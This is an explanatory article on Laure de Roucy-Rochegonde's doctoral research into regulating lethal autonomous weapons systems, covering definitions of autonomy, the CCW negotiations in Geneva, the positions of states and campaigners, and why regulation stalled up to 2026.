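# Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde's doctoral research on regulating lethal autonomous weapons systems

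## What did the thesis ask, and how was the research done?

Lethal autonomous weapons systems are weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. The usual abbreviation is LAWS in English and SALA in French, and newspapers often call them killer robots. States have discussed these weapons at the United Nations since 2014 but have not agreed on a treaty. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, a French political scientist, worked on their regulation at the French Institute of International Relations (Ifri), a think tank in Paris, while writing her doctorate at the Centre for International Research (CERI) of Sciences Po, a Paris university. Her earlier publications are under the name Laure de Rochegonde.

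### The weapons

States disagree on the exact definition of SALA. A text of the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE) excludes remote-controlled systems, because a person keeps control throughout, and automatic systems whose programming makes their action totally predictable.

Between full human control and full autonomy there are many degrees. An analysis from the French Foreign Ministry describes a continuum and divides it into three categories, according to where a person stands in relation to the "loop", the cycle of decisions that ends in an attack:

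- In the loop: the weapon can choose a target and fire only on a human command.
- On the loop: the weapon can do both by itself, but a person supervises and can stop it.
- Out of the loop: no person has a part in the decision once the weapon is active.

In *Deus ex machina*, a study for Ifri, de Rochegonde (2022) reserves the word "autonomous" for the last category. She calls the other weapons "heteronomous", meaning that somebody else sets the rule they follow. She applies the test to two supposed killer robots. In November 2020, media around the world reported that an Israeli robot had killed the Iranian nuclear physicist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh. The weapon was a machine gun that a human operator controlled remotely, and artificial intelligence (AI) improved the aim by allowing for the delay in the video link, the speed of the victim's car and the recoil. The other is the SGR-A1, a sentry gun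 that South Korea placed in the demilitarised zone on its northern border. It can detect targets and decide to open fire, but South Korea has never used it that way, and it can neither move nor adapt to new surroundings, so she classes it as highly automated.

The line between automated and autonomous depends on what a system does when something unexpected happens. In de Roucy-Rochegonde's example, a vehicle that drives itself from one point to another is automated. It becomes autonomous if it can get round an obstacle and find its way again, or choose another route. French military doctrine grades each function of a weapon separately in this way, from navigation and observation to the decision to fire. A weapon can therefore steer itself while a person decides whether to fire, so asking whether a weapon is autonomous is of little use to a lawyer or diplomat unless the question specifies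 a function. French officials have a separate category, lethal weapons systems integrating autonomy (SALIA), for weapons that have some autonomous functions but stay under human command.

In 2022 de Roucy-Rochegonde held that fully autonomous weapons did not exist and would not in the near future. That judgement quickly became dated. In October 2025 a research centre of Médecins Sans Frontières hosted a talk by Ferey and de Roucy-Rochegonde (2025), *Gaza, Ukraine. How AI and drones are transforming the violence of war*. The centre's announcement described autonomous weapons that identify and fire on targets without human intervention as one of the realities of those two wars. The two statements may differ partly because the announcement used "autonomous" more loosely.

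### The talks

The UN discussions take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts or bans particular weapons through separate protocols. One of these, from 1995, bans blinding lasers. A SALA agreement within the CCW would probably be another protocol.

The parties to the convention decided in November 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons. They held informal expert meetings in each of the next three years, then passed the subject to a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which first met in 2017. Despite its name, the group consists of state delegations, and diplomats do much of the talking.

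The CCW works by consensus, so a decision passes only if no state objects. This applies both to the decision to start negotiating an agreement and to the agreement's wording. A single state can therefore block new rules by objecting.

The group still agreed on eleven guiding principles in 2019, according to the timeline in *Autonomous Weapon Systems (AWS)* (2025), a presentation from the International Society for Military Law and the Law of War (ISMLLW). But at a review conference in December 2021, the parties adopted no mandate to negotiate a legally binding instrument, which Bannenberg (2022), in *Encadrement des robots tueurs*, considers a missed opportunity to secure meaningful human control. The UN General Assembly decides by vote, so a single objection cannot block it. It passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 and a second in late 2024. By September 2025,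 39 parties to the CCW had declared the group's work a sufficient basis for negotiations.

### The thesis

Ifri's current biography of de Roucy-Rochegonde describes her as a doctor in political science and an associate researcher at CERI. Her published biographies do not give the thesis's title, research question, method, supervisor, jury or defence date. Readers can look for most of this on theses.fr, the national catalogue of French doctorates, where an entry normally names the supervisor and jury, includes an abstract and indicates whether the text is available to read.

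She defended her thesis between May 2022, when *Deus ex machina* described her as a doctoral student, and October 2025, when the announcement of the talk on Gaza and Ukraine gave her the title of doctor.

The best indication of the thesis's subject is a biography that Ifri published while de Roucy-Rochegonde was a doctoral student at CERI. According to the biography, she worked at Ifri on the regulation of lethal autonomous weapons systems (SALA, in the French acronym) and on international negotiations over advanced arms control, and her interests included disarmament diplomacy. It doesn't specify whether her thesis had the same subject, but the two were probably related. Her current biography adds "normative conflict", a struggle between actors over which rule should apply and what it should mean, to her research subjects at Ifri. The term suits the Geneva talks well, since delegations there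 dispute both the definition of the weapon and the rule, but it is unknown whether it also supplied the thesis's theoretical framework.

There is no public account of the method. Research on a negotiation usually uses some mix of documents, interviews and observation of meetings, so a reader can check for these.

Documents show what a state chose to put on record and when, but they are less reliable on why. Under the consensus rule, a final report contains only what nobody blocked, so a sentence that one delegation had removed leaves no trace unless earlier drafts survive. Later chronologies also contain errors. ISMLLW dates the creation of the GGE to May 2014, when the parties were holding their first informal meeting of experts.

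Interviews can reveal a government's reasons and the internal disagreements that official papers obscure. In *Deus ex machina*, de Roucy-Rochegonde draws on interviews with officers of the French army and navy staffs to show that the two services disagreed on basic vocabulary. The army wanted "drone" for aircraft and "robot" for ground systems, while the navy regarded drones mainly as sensors and robots as the machines that act on a target. But interviewees remember selectively and have a stake in how the story is told. The same caution applies to participants who write their own accounts, such as Jeangène Vilmer, who sat in the French delegation at the expert meetings of 2014, 2015 and 2016 and wrote *Diplomatie des armes autonomes* (2016). Such a witness knows how one delegation saw the meetings but can only infer the other delegations' instructions.

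Observing meetings shows who speaks, who supports whom and which proposals get no response, but not what happens in the private consultations between delegations, where a text often changes.

### The legal question in 2020

De Roucy-Rochegonde described an early version of the problem in a January 2020 paper in Sciences Po's open archive, *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS) in War and Laws of War* (de Rochegonde, 2020). In its subtitle, de Roucy-Rochegonde asks whether killer robots are compatible with international humanitarian law, the law governing conduct in war. The paper opens with Florence Parly, then the French armed forces minister, who said "Terminator will not parade on July 14" in April 2019 when announcing that France would not develop such weapons. The paper uses the US Department of Defense's 2012 definition of a weapon that selects and engages targets by itself once activated.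 It adds that such weapons did not yet exist but would come because of advances in AI and robotics.

The archive's abstract ends there without answering the question in the subtitle. Two years later, *Deus ex machina* recorded doubts about whether these weapons could comply with humanitarian law's principles of distinction, proportionality and precaution, which each raise different difficulties. It also recorded doubts about the right to life and human dignity. Lawyers were already debating these issues. A chapter in a 2018 yearbook, *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems and Their Compatibility with International Humanitarian Law*, examines which legal provisions pose particular challenges and what conditions a weapon would have to meet.

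The principle of distinction requires an attacker to direct force at combatants and military objectives and to spare civilians and civilian objects. A tank is fairly easy to recognise, but people are harder because their legal status can depend on what they are doing. A soldier who surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight becomes protected, and a civilian who takes a direct part in the fighting loses protection for as long as that lasts. A sensor registers shapes, heat and movement, and somebody has to turn these into a judgement about conduct and intention. People who see promise in the technology usually reply that frightened or exhausted soldiers also misjudge, and that a machine can wait before firing because it has no life to protect. That argument depends on the machine recognising people reliably. In 2022 de Rochegonde reported that image recognition based on deep learning, in which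 a program learns patterns from large amounts of data, was not reliable enough for use in a weapon.

Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. The law gives no formula for weighing the two. A commander has to judge whether destroying a bridge justifies the probable deaths of people living beside it, and may later have to answer for that judgement. Writing the judgement into software would mean fixing values in advance for situations nobody has seen. Defenders of autonomy make the serious reply that the commander can weigh the attack before launch and then confine the weapon to a small area and a short time. That works as long as the facts don't change. If a school bus stops on the bridge ten minutes after launch, the commander's assessment is out of date, and the outcome depends on whether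 the weapon can detect the change.

Precaution requires those who plan and carry out an attack to take all feasible steps to spare civilians. They must verify the target, choose means and methods that reduce harm, and cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. A person's place relative to the loop matters most for the duty to cancel. Someone in the loop can withhold approval. Someone on the loop can intervene if the machine is slow enough and displays enough information for them to understand what is happening. If the person is out of the loop, only the weapon itself can cancel the attack.

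Much depends on whether the question concerns the weapon or its use. Humanitarian law bans a weapon if nobody can direct it at a military objective, and few autonomous systems would fail such a broad test. A system that fires at incoming missiles over open sea endangers hardly any civilians, but one with the same degree of autonomy might be impossible to use lawfully in a crowded town. Someone could therefore accept every doubt about the three principles and still prefer limits on place, time and target to a complete ban.

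The opacity of deep learning affects all three principles. De Roucy-Rochegonde noted that, as of 2022, AI researchers could not demonstrate that a deep-learning program had all the properties its makers intended, nor explain how it reached a result. They could do both for older techniques based on explicit rules. Many states are legally required to review a new weapon before adopting it. If nobody can fully explain the weapon's software, the review has to rely on trials, which cover only the situations the testers thought of. De Roucy-Rochegonde also warns against confusing autonomy with deep learning. The objection from opacity is much weaker for a weapon that acts alone on rules engineers can inspect.

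### Doctoral student and Ifri analyst

De Roucy-Rochegonde earned a bachelor's degree and a master's in public policy at Sciences Po, with a year in the War Studies department of King's College London, and worked as a junior editor at the consultancy Roland Berger. According to her older biography, she joined Ifri in 2019, but according to the current one she became a researcher there in March 2020, possibly because she began in another role. She has directed Ifri's Center for Geopolitics of Technology since February 2024 and teaches the ethics of war and arms control at Sciences Po and Paris-Panthéon-Assas University. Her first book, on war in the age of AI, was published in October 2024.

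During the doctorate, she answered to two institutions. Her thesis had to satisfy a supervisor and a jury of academics, while her think-tank study, *Deus ex machina*, had to be useful to its readers, who included the French armed forces. The study belongs to the Observatoire des conflits futurs, a research programme that Ifri runs under a multi-year contract with another French institute, the Fondation pour la recherche stratégique. The staffs of the three armed services steer the programme. According to a notice at the front of the study, the opinions are hers alone, and Ifri describes itself as free of administrative supervision and free to choose its own activities.

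The acknowledgements in *Deus ex machina* mention research interviews in the autumn of 2021 and the winter of 2022, and she spoke to serving staff officers, among others, for the study. A doctoral student without her Ifri affiliation might have waited a long time for those meetings. But the access was to one country's military. It would have been of little help with Russian or American delegates, and might even have counted against her with campaigners for a ban. The study doesn't indicate whether the thesis used the same interviews.

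Any bias from the military link would more likely affect which questions seem worth asking than distort the facts. *Deus ex machina* ends with advice on how France can integrate autonomous functions quickly, which is the sort of advice a military staff would want, and it dismisses the "fantasmes" (fantasies) of activists who expect Terminators on the battlefield. But it also reports the legal doubts plainly, warns that soldiers may trust machines too much, and argues that autonomy will not solve all the French forces' problems. On this evidence, the link's influence is clearer in the choice of subject than in the judgements. The thesis had other readers to satisfy, and checking it for the same bias would mean looking at whom de Roucy-Rochegonde interviewed outside the French state and how much weight she gave their evidence.

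## Which states and organisations shaped the talks, and what did they want?

Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, raised autonomous weapons at the Human Rights Council in 2013. He warned that a weapon that makes its own decisions blurs the line between weapon and warrior. According to Barbé and Badell in *The European Union and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, France, supported by the European Union's delegation in Geneva, proposed moving the discussion to the CCW because the subject was legally and technically complex. The Council can decide by majority vote, but the CCW decides by consensus, so the move made it easier for the military powers to take part and also gave them a veto.

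### The expert meetings, 2014 to 2016

France's disarmament ambassador, Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel, chaired the first informal meeting from 13 to 16 May 2014, and delegations from 87 states took part. Germany chaired the next two meetings, and Jeangène Vilmer puts attendance at 90 states in April 2015 and 95 in April 2016.

By the third meeting, delegates were arguing about whether they needed a definition. China said they first had to know what autonomy meant. Canada saw no use in debating the word out of context, and campaigners suspected that states insisting on a definition were stalling. Negotiators of disarmament treaties usually settle definitions last, which gives the campaigners some support. But Brazil pointed out that states had known about previously banned weapons for decades, while nobody had any experience of autonomous ones. The delegations agreed to continue with a provisional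 definition.

The participants also disagreed about how to describe the human role. Most opponents of the weapons wanted to ban any that lacked "meaningful human control". France found the phrase vague, and also contradictory because it held that a weapon under such control would not be autonomous. The United States preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment", from its own 2012 directive, and the United Kingdom spoke of a partnership between people and computers. As chair, Germany proposed "appropriate human involvement", which no delegation had used before. States then agreed only that their views on such involvement were crucial and needed more consideration. The choice of adjective could matter in a treaty, because "meaningful" suggests a minimum for every weapon, while "appropriate" lets the level vary and probably leaves more of the judgement to each military.

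### From the GGE to the vote of October 2026

The GGE held its first session from 13 to 17 November 2017, chaired by India. France and Germany proposed a political declaration, a possible code of conduct without legal force, and a committee of technical experts. States that wanted a treaty secured a smaller concession in the group's 2017 report, which calls the CCW "a" forum for the subject and so left them free to take it elsewhere.

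The parties accepted the eleven guiding principles in 2019. *Rapport d'information sur les systèmes d'armes létaux autonomes* (De Ganay and Gouttefarde, 2020) reproduces them in full. Under these principles, humanitarian law applies to the weapons, people remain responsible for decisions to use them, and states should check whether a new weapon is lawful. States should also consider the risk that the weapons could be hacked or acquired by terrorists, and should not attribute human qualities to the technology. Two principles suited governments wary of regulation: the talks should not hamper peaceful uses of autonomous technology, and the CCW is an appropriate framework for the subject. None of the eleven bans a weapon or specifies how much human control is enough, which helps explain why all the parties could accept them.

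The parties then asked the group to develop a "normative and operational framework" by 2021. The pandemic delayed its sessions, and the review conference in December 2021 did not adopt a mandate to negotiate. By September 2022 Bannenberg was asking whether negotiations should move outside the CCW.

The UN General Assembly was one alternative to the GGE. Its 2024 resolution, sponsored by Austria and other states, led to consultations in New York on 12 and 13 May 2025, which 96 states attended. The GGE continued in Geneva. According to a committee record from the French National Assembly, 2026 was decisive because the parties had to try to agree on the elements of a future instrument before the November review conference.

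On 29 October 2026 the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, called on the CCW to move to negotiations. The vote was 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, and the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Six days earlier Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador due to chair one of the review conference's main committees, had circulated a draft mandate for fifteen days of negotiation in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol by the end. Seven countries from several regions had asked for a faster timetable, with twenty-five days of talks and a draft in 2027. The conference of the treaty's 128 parties ended in November with what Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, calls a minimal consensus, and without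 a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban.

### States that want binding rules

Pakistan was the first state to call for a ban, in 2013. Ecuador, Egypt, the Holy See and Cuba had joined it by the end of the 2014 meeting. Barbé and Badell counted 28 states calling for a ban by April 2019, in a coalition led by Austria, Brazil and Chile. Many were from the global South, including a large Latin American group.

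Their main argument is that a person must keep control over the decision to kill. Several also appeal to human dignity or the public conscience, and hold that delegating the decision to a machine is wrong even if the machine obeys the law. Jeangène Vilmer objects that nobody defines these terms, and asks whether indiscriminate bombardment by people offends dignity less than discriminating bombardment by a machine. This is a good question, but it doesn't address the view that it matters in itself who decides. Some states, such as Sri Lanka, also had the more material worry that rich countries would get the technology first and war would become still more unequal.

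In their 2020 French parliamentary report, the deputies De Ganay and Gouttefarde note that many of the states that want a ban lack the technology and industry to build such weapons. Those states would lose little from a ban, and it would restrain stronger neighbours. This can't be the whole explanation, because Pakistan, which has nuclear weapons, was the first state to ask for a ban.

Other governments want a mix of bans and limits. The usual two-tier version would ban weapons that nobody can control or use lawfully and restrict the rest, for example by limiting their targets, area or duration of use. In October 2026 Norway asked for a strong mandate covering both "prohibitions and regulations". Egypt, from the original group, was by then pressing for a fixed end date. A treaty can include both approaches, but their supporters may still disagree about which weapons to ban.

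The totals are hard to compare because they measure support for different things. In 2019, 28 states wanted a ban. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots published its own count, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, during the November 2026 conference, but such an instrument could consist largely of limits rather than a ban. The resolution that won 163 votes mentions only "an instrument", which leaves open whether it would be legally binding.

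### The United States, Russia and China

In 2019 Barbé and Badell listed Australia, Israel, South Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States as content with existing law. These states considered a ban premature or even counterproductive, and relied on the duty to review new weapons under Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. Only three of the six voted against the October 2026 resolution, so the group had shrunk or at least become less willing to oppose negotiations openly.

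The United States argued in Geneva that humanitarian law doesn't prohibit autonomy, and that autonomy could improve compliance with the law in many situations. According to De Ganay and Gouttefarde, Washington and its close partners also wanted to avoid restricting their future weapons programmes. By 2026 the United States favoured open-ended discussions and voluntary guidelines.

Russia came to the same preference but was more obstructive. It tried several times to cut the number of days set aside for the subject, which it called a non-issue, and threatened to leave if the talks became formal negotiations on new rules, whether binding or not.

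China proposed banning the use of fully autonomous weapons but not the research that leads to them, and wanted an agreed definition before going further. It also argued that the weapons were not purely conventional, since they could deliver nuclear arms, and that humanitarian law alone was therefore too narrow an approach. Jeangène Vilmer told the French deputies to treat the Chinese position with caution, because China had never ruled out developing or producing autonomous systems. A ban on use alone would let a state stockpile the weapons and train with them, and other states would have little warning if it decided to use them.

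De Roucy-Rochegonde analyses these three powers mainly through their military programmes. *Deus ex machina* (de Rochegonde, 2022) describes an arms race that the United States and China dominate, with Russia close behind and willing to try out prototypes in real operations. She also notes that the many announcements hide serious technical obstacles. *L'Intelligence artificielle change-t-elle la nature de la guerre ?* (de Roucy-Rochegonde, 2026) cites the American Replicator programme, which aims to field thousands of autonomous systems, Russian tests of Marker combat robots in Ukraine, and China's goal of "intelligentised" war. She presents all three as attempts to do without people on the battlefield. Such programmes make reluctance to accept binding rules easier to understand, but they don't prove what instructions the delegations in Geneva had, and China's ambitions have not led it to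 take the same public line as the other two.

### France

France put the subject on the CCW's agenda and then opposed the ban that many states hoped would result. Its diplomats argued that a country should accept limits on its weapons only if its rivals do the same. They pointed to the treaties banning anti-personnel mines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008), which the United States and Russia never joined. Yann Hwang, the disarmament ambassador, told deputies that all the military powers concerned had to take part. Supporters of those treaties could reply that each binds more than a hundred states, including France.

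At the 2016 meeting, the French delegation argued that a preventive ban was premature because autonomous systems might sometimes respect humanitarian law better than people. It promised that France would develop or use such systems only if they proved fully compatible with international law.

In April 2019, Florence Parly promised that Terminator would not parade, which de Rochegonde read as a decision not to develop lethal autonomous weapons at all. This fits awkwardly with the view, which de Ganay and Gouttefarde reported the following year, that France could not consider unilateral commitments. Parly may have been making a political statement about a weapon the French forces did not want anyway, which could explain the apparent conflict.

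After about thirty hearings over nearly seven months, the French deputies concluded that a fully autonomous weapon had no operational value, because a commander must be able to take back control and change the orders. Soldiers told them that armies wanted "neither Rambo nor Terminator". The deputies recommended staying in the CCW and working towards a political commitment, with regular reviews of the technology. They also worried that the controversy would hold back French work on military AI in general.

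They defined a SALA very narrowly. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 72* (2020), the record of the committee debate, they told colleagues that a SALA chooses and attacks a target alone in a changing environment, and that people can regain control only by physically destroying the weapon. They concluded that no such weapon existed.

In April 2021 the Comité d'éthique de la défense, which advises the armed forces minister on ethics, gave the French position its present form. It distinguished SALA from SALIA, which stay under human command. The committee advised France to renounce SALA and accepted SALIA under conditions. In July 2022 France, Germany and five other European states submitted a working paper in Geneva that made a similar distinction. They proposed banning weapons that operate entirely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and regulating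 other weapons with autonomous functions.

Critics object that the distinction between SALA and SALIA lets France renounce a weapon nobody plans to build while it develops the ones that matter. Many campaigners and some states count a weapon with partial autonomy as autonomous. Even under the common definition of SALA, a SALIA could qualify if its commander sets the mission and the machine then picks the targets. Critics were suspicious of France before the French terms existed, and the Campaign's French report, from Human Rights Watch (2018), has a chapter on France's "trouble jeu", or murky game. In 2020 campaigners told the deputies that French diplomacy had no credible equivalent of the red line drawn by the president and the minister.

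France replies that a broad definition would cover weapons already in service. Emmanuel Bresson, an adviser at the armed forces ministry, warned the deputies that it could lead to a ban on systems that France relies on for part of its defence. Officials can add that SALIA remain subject to humanitarian law and to a commander who answers for their use. This is a good argument against banning everything with an autonomous function, but it doesn't show that France is right about which weapons to ban. A treaty could exempt missile defences and still cover a mobile weapon that searches for people to attack.

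The Pendragon project will test the distinction. It is due to give the French army a robotic combat unit of about fifteen ground robots and sixty drones by summer 2027. De Roucy-Rochegonde writes that these machines will be able to carry out missions completely autonomously, and she likens the project to the American, Russian and Chinese programmes. She doesn't specify whether the machines could open fire without a person's approval. If they could, France would have to explain why the unit still counts as SALIA.

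In 2022 de Roucy-Rochegonde's position was closer to the official French concern. *Deus ex machina* presents France's aim as becoming the best "fast follower" behind the three leaders. She also warned that diplomats' poor understanding of the technology could lead to rules that obstruct research, citing the European Defence Fund, which excluded autonomous weapons from funding in 2019.

France has since shifted its position on procedure somewhat. It helped negotiate the 2024 General Assembly resolution and voted for it, according to a government answer published by the Assemblée nationale. But it wanted the consultations to support the GGE's work, not duplicate it, and at the May 2025 meeting it co-signed a statement saying so, read out by Australia. A deputy complained in a written question that this did not go far enough. In another published answer, the government rejected immediate talks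 on a ban treaty, saying that there was no international definition and that such a treaty would not work at present.

### The Red Cross and the Campaign

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots can speak at CCW meetings but take no part in decisions, so they have to persuade delegations.

The ICRC relies on its standing as guardian of humanitarian law and on legal and technical detail. Before the 2016 meeting, it sent states a questionnaire on how they review new weapons. Eleven states, including the United States, Russia and Israel, shared their procedures for the first time. The ICRC also asked governments how people control the automated defences already in use, because it expected autonomous weapons to develop from them. This request was more sensitive, since few states want to reveal how their missile defences work.

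The Campaign, a coalition formed in 2012, had 160 member organisations in 66 countries by 2020. Barbé and Badell found that until 2019 it focused on persuading receptive delegations, partly through events alongside the meetings, and made little use of domestic public pressure. France was a partial exception. In 2018 and early 2019 the French branch, which Human Rights Watch coordinated, published its report, held a press conference and met officials. The coalition now also offers a petition, advice on lobbying politicians and a youth network.

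Some French officials resented the pressure. One told the deputies that campaigners had made the debate "très hystérisé" (very hysterical), and others said the label "killer robots" was a way to frighten people about weapons already in wide use. De Rochegonde shares some of this impatience in *Deus ex machina*. The label is an exaggeration, but it brought public attention to talks that had received very little. Parly used the same image to reassure people.

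The demands of the Campaign and the ICRC overlap more than they once did. In 2020 the Campaign told the deputies that only a treaty banning the weapons would be credible, while the ICRC called the eleven principles a good start and regretted that they set no binding limits. In May 2021 the ICRC recommended new binding rules. These would ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects people cannot sufficiently predict or explain, and would restrict the others by target, place, duration and scale. The Campaign came to support a treaty that combines bans with duties to keep human control.

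The ICRC and the Campaign still differ over the process. Kathleen Lawand, who headed the ICRC's arms unit, described the organisation in 2020 as "agnostic" about the forum, as long as the process was effective and reasonably quick. The Campaign was already looking to the General Assembly, or to an independent process like the ones that banned landmines and cluster munitions, because it expected consensus to produce a weak protocol or none. Before the 2026 review conference, the Campaign demanded a one-year deadline and called a mandate for anything less than a protocol "a meaningless waste of resources". The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement issued on the conference's third day, urged states to act now to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force.

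## Why did regulation stall?

The thesis's answer is unknown because no abstract or summary of its findings is publicly available. The closest available source is *Deus ex machina*, a study de Rochegonde wrote during the doctorate. It says that disputes over the word "autonomy" hold back regulation and that the major powers are in an arms race. Both points could explain the deadlock, but the thesis may weigh them differently or argue something else. The study is mainly about military technology, and none of its three parts is about the Geneva negotiations, so the evidence on the consensus rule comes from other texts.

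### The meaning of "autonomous"

De Rochegonde says debates over the meaning of "autonomy" hinder the development, classification and regulation of weapons. She proposes reserving the word for weapons with the person out of the loop. The American definition she used in 2020 is broader and also covers weapons that a person supervises and can override.

The GGE adopted another broad formula in September 2026. It describes a combination of weapons and technological components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" without an operator's intervention, resulting in loss of life. The formula excludes cases where the people planning or carrying out the attack choose the specific target and timing, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report.

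Two weapons that armed forces have used for decades show how much the choice matters. Phalanx is an American gun that protects warships from incoming missiles. In automatic mode it finds, tracks and fires at targets without an order for each shot, while the crew watches and can stop it. Harpy is an Israeli loitering munition, a small aircraft that carries a warhead. It circles over an area until it detects an enemy air-defence radar, then dives into the radar without anyone approving the target after launch.

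Under de Roucy-Rochegonde's definition, Phalanx is not autonomous, because its crew is on the loop. Harpy seems to be, because no person takes part in the decision once it is in the air. Yet she held in 2022 that nobody could build an autonomous weapon. These two claims are consistent only if an autonomous weapon must also pass her other test, whether it can cope with the unexpected. Harpy fails that test and counts as merely automated, because it searches for kinds of signal that people specified beforehand. A ban that required both conditions would cover neither Phalanx nor Harpy.

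Harpy and Phalanx both fall under the GGE's formula. Harpy selects which radar to attack, and the people operating that radar may die. The Phalanx crew doesn't choose which missile to shoot down or when to fire either. Shooting down a missile kills nobody, but the formula depends on what a system can do, and Phalanx can also fire at aircraft with people on board.

| Definition used in a ban | Phalanx | Harpy |
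|---|---|---|
| Person out of the loop | Not covered | Covered |
| Person out of the loop, and the system copes with the unexpected | Not covered | Not covered |
| GGE formula of September 2026 | Probably covered | Covered |

A navy that relies on guns like Phalanx could accept the narrow ban without losing anything, but would have to reject the broad one. A country that fears its neighbour's loitering munitions might gain nothing from the narrow ban. So part of the quarrel over the word is about who gives up which weapons, and clearer vocabulary would not end it.

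Negotiators can avoid the problem by defining the weapons broadly and banning only some of them. The GGE partly took this approach in the text it agreed in September 2026. It included no specific bans, but it asked states to keep the weapons under responsible human command, to limit the types of target, the duration and the area, and to make it possible to switch a weapon off where feasible. Phalanx would easily meet these conditions. Whether Harpy did would depend on how large an area it searched and for how long.

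In September 2026, delegations agreed by consensus on what the weapons are, but in November they still could not agree to negotiate. The lack of a definition was therefore not the only obstacle, and probably not the main one.

In de Roucy-Rochegonde's defence, the agreement may be shallow. Aurel Sari argues in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the formula leaves important questions open. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* of December 2025 required a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and components, while the final version requires only that they operate together. Sari gives the example of a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so the station would not have been part of the weapon under the older wording.

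Under the new wording, a networked sensor might count as part of an autonomous weapon simply because it can contribute to targeting, and states might then have to give it a legal review. The group's chair told delegates that the new phrase meant the same as the old one and avoided terms they might understand differently. If Sari is right to doubt this, the dispute will return as soon as states negotiate obligations that depend on the definition.

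### Military competition

The arms race that de Rochegonde describes gives states a motive to resist limits, however autonomous weapons are defined. Her evidence for the race is American, Chinese and Russian military research spending, public statements and displays of new systems. She attributes the American and Chinese lead over Russia largely to the two countries' big civilian digital industries, which feed military projects. In Ifri's presentation of the study, she adds that autonomy seems to offer a remedy for shrinking armies and a lower tolerance of casualties, pressures that would exist even without a rival.

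She also gives rough worldwide counts of systems that integrate some autonomy. There were about ten thousand models of aerial drone, a few thousand systems for use on or under the sea, and about a thousand for land, where difficult terrain held development back. These figures show how widely armed forces wanted autonomy, but are a poor measure of how many systems used it to kill. On the sea's surface, autonomy mostly served navigation, and underwater systems mapped their surroundings or dealt with mines. CORDIS's *Le rôle de l'IA dans la guerre*, the European Union's description of a research project on autonomous weapons, gives a much smaller figure for systems that can track targets autonomously: states use more than 130. Most of what de Rochegonde counted could probably have continued under a treaty that regulated only the decision to fire.

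Rivals could not easily check whether a state was obeying such a treaty. Inspectors can count missiles or measure a warship, but two drones may differ only in a software setting that makes one wait for an operator's approval. A government could show inspectors a drone that complied and change the setting after they left. It would also hesitate to let them read the code, which would reveal how its weapons find targets and perhaps how to deceive them.

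Two rivals may both prefer mutual restraint to an arms race, but each would do worst if it alone held back, because its weapons might have to wait for a person's approval while the enemy's did not. If neither can see what the other is doing, a promise gives little protection, and even a government that does not want to cheat has reason to keep the option of developing autonomous weapons.

This can't be a complete explanation, because states have accepted limits they could not verify. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers has no inspection system, and according to 日本時事新聞, 111 states had joined it by May 2026. Armies could give up blinding lasers and keep the lasers they use for range-finding and guidance, but giving up autonomy in targeting could mean losing to a faster opponent. Verification probably matters most when a weapon is valuable enough to tempt a state to cheat.

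*Deus ex machina* presents the race as happening "despite" the campaigns for a moratorium, which is a claim that the campaigns were weak. The idea that the race caused the deadlock in Geneva is a further inference. China's conduct fits poorly with that inference, because China is one of the two leaders in the race in de Roucy-Rochegonde's account, but it abstained on the October 2026 resolution that the other two powers opposed.

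### Campaign strategy and military practice

Some political scientists put more of the blame on the campaigners. They think the campaigners copied a strategy from earlier disarmament efforts and that it was poorly suited to autonomous weapons. They compare the campaign with those against blinding lasers and anti-personnel mines.

The harm from blinding lasers was simple to explain because people can easily imagine being blinded. The ICRC held four expert meetings between 1989 and 1991 and mainly tried to persuade governments, without a large public campaign. The United States first opposed a ban, then adopted a national policy against using the weapons and became a leading supporter of the ban. It also got the narrow wording it wanted, which covers only weapons designed to blind permanently. The CCW produced weaker rules on mines, so a group of states and non-governmental organisations left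 and concluded a separate treaty in 1997.

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots adopted much of this model. It argued that the weapons could not distinguish civilians from combatants, demanded a ban, and kept open the option of leaving the CCW. But autonomy is a function that many weapons can have, and it is less clear that every such weapon would break humanitarian law. These critics recommended arguing from human dignity, seeking a duty to keep human control instead of a ban, and pressing for majority voting inside the CCW.

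The Campaign later moved towards some of this advice by supporting a mix of bans and duties of control. By September 2026, more than 70 states were ready to negotiate on the basis of the GGE's draft, up from about 40 a year earlier, according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) by Automated Decision Research, the Campaign's own monitoring team. The states with a strong military interest in autonomy did not follow. Strategy may therefore explain how many states supported a treaty better than it explains why the United States and Russia refused one. A different approach before 2020 might still have won over Washington, as it did with lasers, but the military stakes were much lower for lasers.

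In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and International Norms*, Bode and Huelss (2022) question the assumption that rules come mainly from negotiations. They define norms as standards of appropriateness and argue that armed forces create such standards by using weapons, often before diplomats have agreed on anything. Their main example is the armed drone. No treaty bans drones as a category, and states that had them began to treat targeted killing as an acceptable use of force, departing from earlier understandings. On this view, each new weapon with some autonomy in targeting makes the next one seem more normal, and by the time states agree on a treaty, the practice may be too well established to change.

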